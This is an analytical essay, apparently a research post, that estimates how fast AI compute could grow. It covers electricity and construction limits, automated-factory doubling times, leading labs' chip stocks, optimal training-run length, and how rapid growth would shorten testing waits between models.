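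In practice, growth would have to stop sooner, because people need most of these resources for other things. If AI could take a tenth of the world's electricity or a tenth of its output, compute could double only three or four times. A single country would reach its limit sooner than the world would. According to Epoch AI, 30 GW is about 5% of average power generation in the United States and 2.5% in China. An industry that started with 30 GW in one country could therefore double 4.3 times before using all the electricity in the United States, or 5.3 times in China.

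More efficient chips would delay the electricity limit, but not by much. If energy efficiency keeps improving by a third each year, it adds only a quarter of a doubling in seven months. If every chip instead reached the central estimate of the CMOS limit immediately, and cooling and other equipment improved in proportion, the world's electricity would allow about seven and a half more doublings than with today's chips. Compute that doubled every month would still need all of that electricity after a little over 14 months.

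### A full year of doubling

Epoch AI's estimate of 30 GW for the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 works out at 1.5 kilowatts per H100e.

After 12 monthly doublings, there would be 82 billion H100e, or about ten for every person alive. They would need about 120 TW, which is 33 times the world's electricity generation and six times its total energy use.

The Earth could get rid of the heat from those chips. Their 120 TW, spread over its surface, would be about 0.24 watts per square metre, roughly a tenth of the warming effect of the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air. The difficulty during the first year would be building the power plants.

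Ten months later, the chips would release as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The Earth would then have to radiate twice as much heat. Because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, the Earth's absolute temperature would have to increase by about 19%, which would raise the average surface temperature by more than 50°C. Solar power would avoid most of the extra heat, but the panels would have to cover the whole planet and turn all the light into electricity.

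Weekly doubling would produce 9 × 10^22 H100e in a year, and they would need about a third of the Sun's total power output. If the equipment for each H100e weighed only a kilogram, all of it would outweigh the Moon.

These totals assume that the stock starts doubling every month immediately, but factories would have to speed up first. Cumulative sales rose from about 16 million H100e to 20 million in the last quarter of 2025, an average of 1.3 million a month. To double the stock in one month, factories would have to produce 15 times as much. If monthly sales doubled every month from 1.3 million, the stock would take just over three months to double for the first time. After about half a year, its doubling time would be close to one month.

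### How much would have to be under construction

Builders have to start work on new capacity long before anyone can use it. Let K be the capacity in operation now, T the doubling time and L the lead time. After a period of L, the capacity in operation has to be K × 2^(L/T). Everything that opens by then must already be under construction, so the construction backlog is:

backlog = K × (2^(L/T) − 1)

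The table gives the backlog as a multiple of the capacity in operation.

| Lead time | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 0.04 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 122 days | 0.4 | 15 | about 180,000 |
| 1 year | 1.5 | about 4,100 | 4.5 × 10^15 |
| 2 years | 5.3 | 17 million | 2 × 10^31 |

At today's nine-month doubling time, a two-year lead time requires about five times as much compute under construction as in operation. Because new chips do more work per watt, the sites under construction need only about 2.6 times as much power as those in operation.

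Known projects fall a little short of the power growth needed for compute to keep doubling every nine months. The 93 large AI sites that the IEA tracks had 17 GW in operation in September 2026 and should reach 50 GW, so their backlog was 1.9 times their working capacity. If the remaining 33 GW took two years to build, their power would double about every 15 months, rather than the 13 months needed. Developers could still close the gap with sites they can finish in under two years.

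Even if every builder matched the 122 days that xAI took in Memphis, a monthly doubling would require the industry to have 15 times its current capacity under construction at any moment. Buyers spent about $316 billion on AI chips in 2024 and 2025. At the same prices, 15 times as many chips would cost $4.7 trillion, more than three times JPMorgan's forecast for all AI capex in 2027.

If capacity doubled every month and each site took two years to build, the capacity under construction would be 17 million times the capacity in operation. With 30 GW in operation, the unfinished data centres would need about four times as much power as the Earth absorbs from the Sun.

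Small delays would also matter far more than they do now. If every project opened a month late, capacity would be 7% below plan with a nine-month doubling time, 50% below with a one-month doubling time, and about 95% below with a one-week doubling time.

Investors would face a similar risk from wrong forecasts. Under monthly doubling, a company with a 122-day lead time has to build for 16 times today's demand. If demand doubled every six weeks instead, more than half of that capacity would be idle when it opened.

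Chip factories would also need backlogs, because they start making a processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. If shipments doubled every month, a factory would have to start 13 processors for each one it shipped that day. If they doubled every week, it would have to start about 65,000.

Chipmakers wait even longer for factory equipment, 12 to 18 months by Epoch AI's estimate. Once AI chips took up all existing factory capacity, monthly doubling would require between 4,000 and 260,000 times as many machines on order as in use.

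New factories built in the United States between 2010 and 2020 took about two and a half years to construct, not counting permits. Federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, although Epoch AI expects them to cause less delay now. If AI's power use doubled every month during a review of that length, it would grow from 30 GW to more than the Sun's power output.

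### What could double every month for a while

A single company or data centre can increase its compute much faster than the world can, because it can use existing chips or take a larger share of new ones.

When xAI opened its first Colossus data centre, the site's capacity doubled about every 11 days, from about 25,000 H100 equivalents on 11 August 2024 to 100,000 on 2 September, according to estimates by Epoch AI. The next doubling took five and a half months. The first 100,000 H100s equalled only 7% of the H100 and H200 chips that Nvidia sold in the second and third quarters of 2024, so xAI could get them without any increase in world production.

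Meta's Prometheus site followed a similar pattern. Its capacity grew from 92,000 H100e in mid-October 2025 to 410,000 in mid-January 2026, doubling about every six weeks. It then took more than four months to reach 760,000.

Such bursts look more impressive than they are because every new site starts from zero, so the first buildings to open multiply its capacity many times over. A chart of working chips also leaves out the months of construction before that. The dates are approximate too.

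Renting lets a company expand without waiting for construction, as Anthropic did by renting Colossus 1 from xAI. That data centre has nearly 300,000 H100e, and Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic already had at least a million at the end of 2025, so the deal increased its capacity by 30% at most. To double its capacity every month, Anthropic would need another such deal within 12 days, and each later deal would have to be larger.

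Competition for existing chips mainly makes them more expensive. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the early months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic is the most likely reason.

OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they rented or bought all the rest, their capacity would grow by 2.3 to 2.7 doublings, enough for less than three months of monthly doubling.

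Small developers could keep doubling at these rates for longer than large ones. Cloud companies rent out hundreds or a few thousand chips at short notice, and Epoch AI reports that Google Cloud let customers reserve up to 1,024 TPUs. A laboratory that began with 16 could reach that limit by doubling its supply six times, which could take six months, or even six weeks, if it had the money.

Large companies can also move chips between their own departments. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, probably used slightly less than half of the company's compute. DeepMind could double its compute once by taking everything, but Google would have to shut down its cloud customers' AI work and the systems that choose what its users see. In mid-2025, Meta split its AI compute about equally between frontier AI and recommendation systems, which help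 it sell advertising, so moving all of it to frontier AI would also give only about one doubling.

A single type of work, such as OpenAI's use of coding agents, can double more times than that because it starts from a much smaller share of the company's compute.

Sales of a new product can grow quickly by replacing sales of an older one. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 6,100 H100s in the third quarter of 2022 and 422,000 H100s and H200s in the fourth quarter of 2023, so sales doubled every two and a half months. Over the same period, the total computing capacity of the AI chips Nvidia sold each quarter doubled only about every six months, because many buyers would otherwise have bought the older A100.

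The largest expansion plans are much slower than these bursts. In June 2026, Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone arranged financing for the first gigawatt of their 20 GW plan, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Completing the plan by the end of 2028 would mean doubling about every seven months. OpenAI forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. If that means 12 GW by the end of 2027, its power capacity would double every nine months.

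### What lasting monthly growth would need

For AI compute to keep doubling every month, the industry would have to cut its lead times from years to weeks. The lead time for a large data centre is now about 2.7 times the doubling time. At that ratio, companies would have 81 days to get from a decision to a working data centre under monthly doubling, and 19 days under weekly doubling.

Making and packaging a chip takes about 112 days, and Epoch AI allows another 150 days for fitting out a finished building, although the two can overlap. Some stages have become much quicker. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and by late that year it needed only weeks. Chip fabrication will be harder to speed up, because a wafer has to go through hundreds of steps in order.

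Companies could avoid some of the delay by building ahead of demand. With enough empty data centres, power plants and stored chips for 15 times today's capacity, they could double the compute in use every month for four months. Capacity in use would then be 16 times today's, and another four monthly doublings would require a reserve 15 times that size.

For output to double every month, the number of factories would also have to double every month, as would the capacity of the companies that make their machines and of those companies' suppliers. An essential supplier that grew only 30% a year would soon hold back all the others. People could not train enough new workers at this speed, so automated factories would have to build more automated factories.

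Energy supply would have to grow just as fast. After seven monthly doublings, AI would need about as much electricity as the world generates now, and the eighth would add the same amount again. The IEA expects the world to add enough renewable power each year to supply an average of about 180 GW. At that rate, it would take roughly 20 years to build the plants needed for the eighth month alone.

Growth beyond 22 doublings would need more energy than the Earth receives from the Sun. Builders could put solar collectors and chips in space, where far more sunlight is available, but transporting them would add to the lead time. A spacecraft takes about seven months to reach Mars, and compute that doubled every week would grow a billionfold in that time.

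## Whether automated factories could double that fast

Industry grows slowly partly because a company can buy more machines but can't manufacture people to run them. If AI could do the mental work and robots the physical work, factories could build the robots and machines for more factories, including chip plants. Industry would then grow like a population, with a doubling time that depends on how quickly it can build a copy of itself.

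### Early predictions

In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described how computers might speed up their own improvement. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) quotes the opening of his essay. Yudkowsky starts from the rule that computing speed doubles every two years, then supposes that AI systems running on those computers do the research. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months. The sixth would take about three weeks, and infinitely many would fit into four years.

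Yudkowsky (1998) explained in *Singularity* that he had meant this to illustrate positive feedback and did not consider it plausible. He wrote that nothing justified extending the doubling indefinitely, and that the picture left out nanotechnology and gains in intelligence as opposed to speed. Later, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he imagined giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years in the future, but rejected the idea that chips would then improve ten times as fast. Leitl (1996) doubted even the starting point, replying on a mailing list that progress came in jumps and that memory bandwidth was hardly rising. Memory bandwidth is still a problem for AI chips.

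The inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed a gentler acceleration, which he called the law of accelerating returns. He estimated that computing power doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end, so the number of doublings per year tripled in a century. If it kept tripling every century, computing power would be doubling monthly by around 2226. Chips have improved more slowly than even that trend, with performance per dollar doubling only about every two and a half years since the early 2010s.

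In the summer of 1980, NASA studied a factory that could copy itself. In the design, published in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), a 100-ton "seed" would land on the Moon and build a duplicate from lunar soil and sunlight in one year. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* explains that 100 tons was about the mass of four Apollo lunar landers, and that NASA could plausibly have delivered that much.

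The same book uses the example of making a million tons of solar cells. A single plant that did not copy itself would need 6,000 years. If the plants doubled every year, there would be 4,096 of them after 12 years, and they could finish the job in another 18 months.

The design depended on closure, meaning that the factory can make all its own parts. The NASA team argued that closure was plausible. To prove it, they would have had to list every part down to the screws and show that the factory could make them all from raw elements within the year.

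### How to calculate a doubling time

The simplest estimate is the payback time, the time a set of machines needs to produce its own value. Any delay before new machines start work makes growth slower. If P is the payback time and L is the delay, the growth rate g satisfies:

g = (1/P) × e^(−g × L)

The doubling time is then (ln 2)/g. In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, puts the cost of a humanoid robot at $30,000 and the value of the labour it replaces at $30 an hour. A robot working all 8,760 hours of the year would produce about $263,000 of value, so it would pay for itself in six weeks. The table shows how fast such robots would multiply if all their work went into making more robots.

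| Delay before a new robot starts work | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | just under 1 month |
| 1 month | 1.5 months |
| 3 months | 2.3 months |
| 6 months | 3.3 months |
| 1 year | 5 months |

When delays are long, cheaper robots make little difference. With a six-month delay, halving the price shortens the doubling time only from 3.3 months to 2.5. For the robots to double every month despite that delay, each would have to produce its own value in about 16 hours.

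The example is also too generous, because it assumes a robot's work stays worth $30 an hour no matter how many robots there are, and it leaves out the extra mines, power plants and factories the robots would need.

### Why the estimates start at about a year

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) try to include that other equipment. They expect AI to begin by directing human workers, perhaps through phones and sensors, and guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then gradually replace those workers and begin to build more robots.

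Davidson and Hadshar's main estimate compares the output of factories with their cost. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022, using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, these assets would take about two years to produce their own value. Labour accounts for roughly half the cost of making new equipment, but they expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh this. They also think better management by AI could make growth two to four times as fast, which would bring the doubling time to a year or less.

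A second estimate starts from a $100,000 robot that does the work of six people earning $40,000 each, and so would pay for itself in five months. But today's price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owners spread that cost over perhaps ten years. If robots doubled every year, the cost of new factories would have to be recovered within a year, so that part of the robot's price would rise tenfold. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace expensive human planning and design. They call their work a rough research note, and one appendix ends with an initial doubling time of "a few years".

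Binder's estimate is more thorough. He combines American input-output tables, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, with data on their buildings and equipment. He then calculates the fastest steady growth possible if the economy reinvested everything it produced. He allows for the cost of robots and computers, poorer ores, more expensive energy and construction delays. The economy would double every 14 months with factories staffed around the clock, or every nine months with no downtime at all.

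These figures assume today's production methods. Binder then considers methods better suited to cheap robot labour, such as equipment built to last a few years instead of decades, and steel mills like those of 1947, which used more workers and less machinery. Those changes cut the doubling time to between four and eight months, but he assumes AI would eliminate all the time spent on permits.

New AI compute already doubles every nine months, so a fully automated economy would not necessarily make it grow faster. But compute now grows by taking a larger share of the world's money, wafers and electricity. If the supply of all three also doubled every nine months, compute could keep growing at this pace for much longer.

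It would take years to reach that point. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates that electricity generation would double about four years after AI became able to do all human work, and again two years later. Today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods, but it has few robots and too few of the machine tools needed to build them. The automated economy would eventually double about every 20 months if people consumed half of its output.

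### Robot production in 2026

Robot makers are still far from producing an industrial workforce. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly production has grown since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
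| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Humanoids have the shortest doubling time partly because production started from almost nothing. Most buyers want them for research or marketing, since humanoids can do little useful work yet. Production of robotic arms, which do most of today's industrial robot work, has grown far more slowly.

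If humanoid production doubled every month, manufacturers would run out of parts within five months. Each robot needs high-precision gearboxes called reducers in its joints, and Denain and Rivière calculate that current world output could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year. Manufacturers couldn't open new plants in time, because a robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West.

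During the Second World War, when demand was extreme and governments could redirect entire industries, American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year and output of synthetic rubber grew 4.65-fold. Fighter plane output therefore doubled about every eight months and synthetic rubber output about every five and a half, both much slower than monthly doubling.

Denain and Rivière think that if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. That would mean doubling production every seven or eight months from its 2025 level. They don't count robots helping to build more robots, so later growth could be faster. But billions of people do physical work, and even 10 million robots a year would replace only a small part of it.

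### Three ways for AI to produce more compute

Automation would affect some sources of compute before others. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI could write better software, design better chips, or control robots that build more chip factories. They estimate the chance that each loop alone could make progress accelerate, setting aside human obstacles such as regulation and war.

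| Feedback loop | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 10^13-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to make enough new chips | 65% | 10^6-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | 80% | 10^5-fold on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues are most confident about chip production because twice as many robots should be able to build twice as many factories. If the robots also improved, output would more than double. In software and chip design, by contrast, new ideas become harder to find. But chip production has the longest delays, and they expect AI to automate it last because it involves everything from mining to running a factory.

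Their estimate for chip technology looks high. It is a millionfold gain, but CMOS chips can probably become only 207 times more energy efficient, so most of the gain would have to come from other kinds of hardware. Their estimate for chip production is about 17 doublings, which would take about 17 months at one doubling a month.

### How short the doubling time could become

Products usually get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from data on other industries that the number of robots would have to double one to five times before a robot costs half as much to make. Each halving of the cost would halve the doubling time. The table starts with a doubling time of one year.

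| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Doublings before growth becomes monthly | Time to reach monthly growth | Doublings before growth becomes weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | about 2 years | 6 |
| 3 | 11 | 4.5 years | 18 |
| 5 | 18 | 7 years | 29 |

With a value of three, which matches the economy as a whole, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last, almost the same as the 80% in the curve described at the start.

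Davidson and Hadshar think even the slowest of these cases has enough room to grow. Manufacturers have made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far, and 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 10^14 of them if they were as efficient as the human body. That is about a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings, and by then the doubling time could have fallen to days or hours.

The mines, factories and power plants behind those robots can't multiply a billionfold, because they start from a much larger base. Powering 10^14 robots would take about 10,000 terawatts, roughly 500 times the world's present energy use. If energy use grew in step with industry, industry could double only nine times before it used that much. If costs halved with every three doublings, the doubling time would fall from 12 months to a month and a half. If halving costs took five doublings, it would fall only to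 about three and a half months. For industry to double weekly, costs would have to fall almost as fast as in the most optimistic case, or factories would have to use far less energy. Davidson and Hadshar warn that some equipment might improve more slowly than robots and hold back growth.

Energy equipment also takes time to generate as much energy as was used to make it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and generates 10 a day, it needs ten days to produce enough energy for a copy. In the fourth part of his series, Binder calculates that with present technology, the power sector of a solar-powered economy would take 1.6 years to generate the energy used to build it. Most of that energy goes into making panels that last for decades.

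Binder therefore designed, with help from an AI model, a thin plastic solar film that would last only a year. A system with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines would take about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. With factories and delays included, the system could double every 16 days at best. His four versions have minimum doubling times between 9 and 23 days. Energy therefore wouldn't rule out monthly doubling, but none of these versions could double every week.

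Nobody has built such a system, and it depends on a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet make at scale. At about 100 terawatts, it would use up the known reserves of iodine and caesium. Binder thinks designers could find substitutes, but he is less sure about robots and chips, which need longer supply chains and might limit growth more than energy does.

### What living things can and can't prove

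Some self-replicating systems in nature double much faster than this. Some bacteria and algae double within hours, and the fastest duckweeds, which are tiny floating plants, double in less than two days. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that fruit fly populations can double in about a day and rat populations in six weeks. They conclude that machines could eventually double in days or weeks.

Algae and duckweed show that no law of physics prevents a system from copying itself that quickly using sunlight and common materials. Flies and rats are weaker evidence because they eat food that other organisms have made, whereas an industrial system would have to produce its own inputs. Even with ready-made food, rats take longer than a month to double.

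Organisms also grow quickly because they are small, can absorb simple nutrients directly from their surroundings, and only have to make more of themselves. Binder points out that algae can't generate electricity for a grid or send it over long distances. A chip plant needs extremely pure silicon, machines that position patterns to within nanometres, and hundreds of steps in the right order. No organism produces AI chips as it grows, so biological doubling times are very weak evidence of how fast a chip industry could copy itself.

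Davidson and Hadshar suggest that tiny replicators could follow instructions from AI and build larger machines, which would build the rest of the economy. They acknowledge that a fruit fly's brain can't run arbitrary software. Engineers would have to combine an organism's speed with an industrial economy's versatility, and nothing in nature has both.

### Whether one slow step would hold everything back

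Chip plants depend on thousands of specialised suppliers, and the slowest essential one would hold back all the others. Economists call such inputs weak links. When one input can't replace another, no amount of the first makes up for a shortage of the second.

Binder replies that a few tasks that only people can do wouldn't limit growth for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of labour. He expects AI to have automated the remaining tasks by then. This is a good answer if the economy doubles every year, because a 20-fold increase would take more than four years. But at one doubling a month, engineers would have little more than four months to automate the hardest tasks.

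Readers of the series raised the same objection about leading-edge chips. Binder answered that they account for a small share of all industrial equipment, and that the industry could make up for long lead times by starting more production earlier. But he had not studied the chip industry in detail, and he acknowledged that his data might hide a bottleneck inside a larger sector. An economy might also get by with older kinds of chip for a while. That would help robots and factories more than it would help AI compute, which depends on having as many advanced chips as possible.

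Raw materials seem less likely to stop growth. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, and Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would reduce the economy's growth rate by less than a twentieth. Oil is a bigger problem, because building enough equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the reserves. If solar or nuclear power replaced fossil fuels at the costs expected for 2030, the doubling time would rise to about a year and a half. These calculations include the cost of mining but mostly leave out the time it takes to find a deposit and open a mine.

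Governments could also slow or forbid construction. Binder expects competition to weaken such rules, since a state or country that allowed automated factories would soon outproduce its neighbours. He is probably right that a worldwide ban would be hard to maintain. But permits would take time even without a ban, and monthly doubling leaves almost no room for delay.

### Why economists doubt such fast growth

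Most economists expect AI to raise growth by a few percentage points at most. Binder thinks this amounts to predicting that AI won't automate all work, which is a claim about technology. His own calculation assumes full automation, so it can't show how likely that assumption is to hold.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, examined nine arguments against very fast growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation. They judged most of them unlikely to be decisive, because AI workers could multiply along with machines and rapid automation would greatly increase output. They still concluded that high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted. By explosive growth they mean growth about ten times as fast as today's. At 30% a year, output would double every 2.6 years, which is far slower than doubling every month.

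The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* criticises such models for depending on a "knife-edge" assumption. Suppose output is proportional to K^α, where K is the stock of machines, including robots. The doubling time stays constant only if α is exactly 1, so that twice as many machines produce twice as much. Growth eventually slows if α is lower and accelerates without limit if it is higher.

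If α is close to 1, though, the doubling time changes slowly. If α is 0.9, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, so an economy that first doubled in a year would still double in two years after ten doublings. If α is 1.1, the doubling time would fall to six months after ten doublings and to one month after 36.

Davidson and Hadshar's learning rates correspond to an α between 1.2 and 2. Scarce materials, permits and slow suppliers would reduce α. Nobody has measured it for an economy in which machines do all the work.

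## How much compute next-generation systems would have

Automated factories will come too late for the next few generations of AI models. Developers will train those models on chips they already use, have ordered or can take over from other users. The compute used to train a new model therefore depends on how much compute its developer has, what share of it goes into the training run and how long the run lasts.

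### What the leading laboratories have

The table gives the median estimates for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 2024 figures for every laboratory except OpenAI come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The figures for both years cover research, training and serving users, on owned or rented chips.

| Laboratory | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval for 2025 |
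|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five together had about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, four times as many as a year earlier, while the world's stock tripled. Their share of the world's working AI compute was 38% if 16 million H100e were running, or half if only 12 million were.

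Among companies that rent their chips, OpenAI has the most reliable figure because it has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres. Epoch AI converted that power into chips using Nvidia's sales mix, then checked the result against OpenAI's cloud spending. The two methods nearly agree for 2025 but differ for 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 H100e. OpenAI's capacity grew 4.5-fold or 3.2-fold in 2025, depending on the method.

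The other estimates involve more guesswork. The estimate for Anthropic depends on a memo in which OpenAI, its main competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW. For DeepMind, Epoch AI started from Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. It then guessed that DeepMind's work takes 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half.

Labs also rent chips to each other, so their capacities can change quickly. In mid-2026 SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in Memphis, but about 1.1 million remained for its own lab after the Anthropic deal. It has since agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google from October for $920 million a month.

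### Experiments, training runs and customers

An AI lab divides its chips among experiments, the final training run for each new model, and inference. According to Epoch AI, experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, but in 2025 inference used about half, and research and training together used the rest.

Anthropic, by contrast, increased its spending on compute and infrastructure from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its share prospectus, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates how the company divided that spending.

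| Use of Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) |

These shares can change at short notice. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says customers want more than it can supply, so it could serve more customers by cutting back on research.

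Final training runs may get only a small part of the total. About half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, or 900,000 H100e, was for research and training. If experiments still took 90% of that, as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2024, final runs would have had an average of 90,000 H100e. At 40% of peak speed, those chips could do about 2 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, four times the estimate for Grok 4.

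The size of the largest data centre probably doesn't limit the size of training runs. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's each month. That is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the site could have repeated the largest known training run in a month.

### How long the leaders can outgrow the world

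In May 2026 Josh You of Epoch AI argued that OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the world total for only a few years, because they already had 15% to 20% of it at the end of 2025. If the laboratories start with a share s, and each year their compute grows g-fold and the world's grows w-fold, then after t years their share is:

share = s × (g/w)^t

In his example s is 20%, g is 4 and w is 3, so the share grows by a third each year. The table compares this rate with other plausible ones. The last row starts from the 38% that all five laboratories used.

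| Starting share | Laboratories' growth a year | World growth a year | Time to reach half of all compute | Time to reach all of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (You's example) | 4x | 3x | 3.2 years | 5.6 years |
| 20% | 4x | 2.5x | 1.9 years | 3.4 years |
| 20% | 3x | 2.5x | 5 years | 8.8 years |
| 38% (five laboratories) | 4x | 3x | 11 months | 3.3 years |

The second row uses the recent growth rate of new compute and suggests that the two companies could reach half of the world's total around the end of 2027. The third row shows how much that date depends on the companies' growth rate, which the 2024 estimates leave uncertain.

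Taking over existing chips will also get harder, because cloud companies have already promised much of their capacity to other customers under long contracts.

You's example treats the two growth rates as independent, but the laboratories' compute is part of the world total. If their 20% share quadruples in a year while the total triples, everyone else's compute must grow 2.75-fold. If both groups kept growing at those rates for five years, the laboratories would have 62% of the total, instead of the 84% implied by continued fourfold and threefold growth, and the total would be growing 3.5-fold a year instead of threefold. The laboratories can therefore keep up their pace only if world production accelerates.

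Once the laboratories' growth depends on the world total, quadrupling compute every year would require capital spending to grow 2.7- to 3.1-fold a year, if compute per dollar rises 30% to 49% a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $7 trillion to $9.5 trillion in 2029. You thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Even without that acceleration, he doesn't expect AI progress to stop, because chips would keep improving and the stock of chips would grow for years even if spending stayed flat.

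Anthropic's orders suggest that its own growth will continue for now. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice the company's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Tom's Hardware and thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* put the total commitment at roughly $800 billion, while Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives the lower figure in its title.

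### The best length for a training run

A longer run does more computation, but the developer has to start it earlier, on worse hardware. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and can't change its chips once training begins. If a run lasts L months and the available computing speed doubles every T months, the compute it gets is proportional to:

L × 2^(−L/T)

The first factor rises with the length of the run, and the second falls because the chips are older. The derivative is 2^(−L/T) × (1 − L × ln 2 / T), which is zero when:

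L = T / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 T

The best run therefore lasts 1.44 doubling times. Its chips provide 37% of the speed available to a run started on the last day.

A run also commits the developer to the training methods available when it starts, so expected improvements in software shorten the best run length, as improvements in chips do. Epoch AI assumes that software efficiency triples each year and that the computing speed a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. The product of the two doubles every 5.9 months, which gives a best length of 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The leading runs are likely to reach this limit of about nine months in 2027.

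That limit may be too long. If software efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, and price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year, the best length is only 4.4 months. But missing the best length loses fairly little compute. A run half as long still gets 82% of the maximum, and a run twice as long gets 74%.

If available compute doubled every month, a training run would get the most compute by lasting about six weeks. If it doubled every week, the best length would be ten days. A three-month run would get 71% of the maximum compute under monthly doubling but only 0.3% under weekly doubling, because a competitor could start 80 days later and still use far more compute.

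Epoch AI leaves growing budgets out of its estimate because developers can probably add new chips to a run in progress. Adding chips would make long runs less wasteful, but the early months would still contribute little to the total compute. If a developer could add every new chip immediately, seven-eighths of a long run's compute would come from its last three doubling times.

If a developer trains models back to back, with each run lasting the best length, each model gets 2.7 times as much compute as the one before, whatever the doubling time. A generational jump of about 100-fold, like those between the early GPT models, would take five years if compute doubled every nine months, less than seven months if it doubled every month, and less than seven weeks if it doubled every week.

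### Older chips and time for testing

The effect of rapid doubling on the value of older chips would depend on its cause. If the doubling came only from factories making more chips of the same kind, each old chip would remain as useful as a new one, but under monthly doubling, chips more than a year old would make up only 1/4,096 of the total.

If a one-month doubling came from better or cheaper chips, old chips would lose half their rental value every month. Over its life, a chip would earn only 1.44 times its first month's rent, so its owner would have to charge about 70% of the purchase price in that first month to recover the cost, before paying for electricity. At the present 49% yearly improvement in price-performance, a chip can earn about 30 times its first month's rent, so owners can recover the cost over several years.

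Developers would also have less time to test each model before the next one arrived. In November 2026 Anthropic introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. The table shows how much available compute would grow during such waits.

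| Length of the wait | Doubling every 9 months | Doubling every month | Doubling every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4% | 38% | 4-fold |
| 60 days | 16% | 3.9-fold | 380-fold |
| 90 days | 26% | 7.8-fold | about 7,400-fold |

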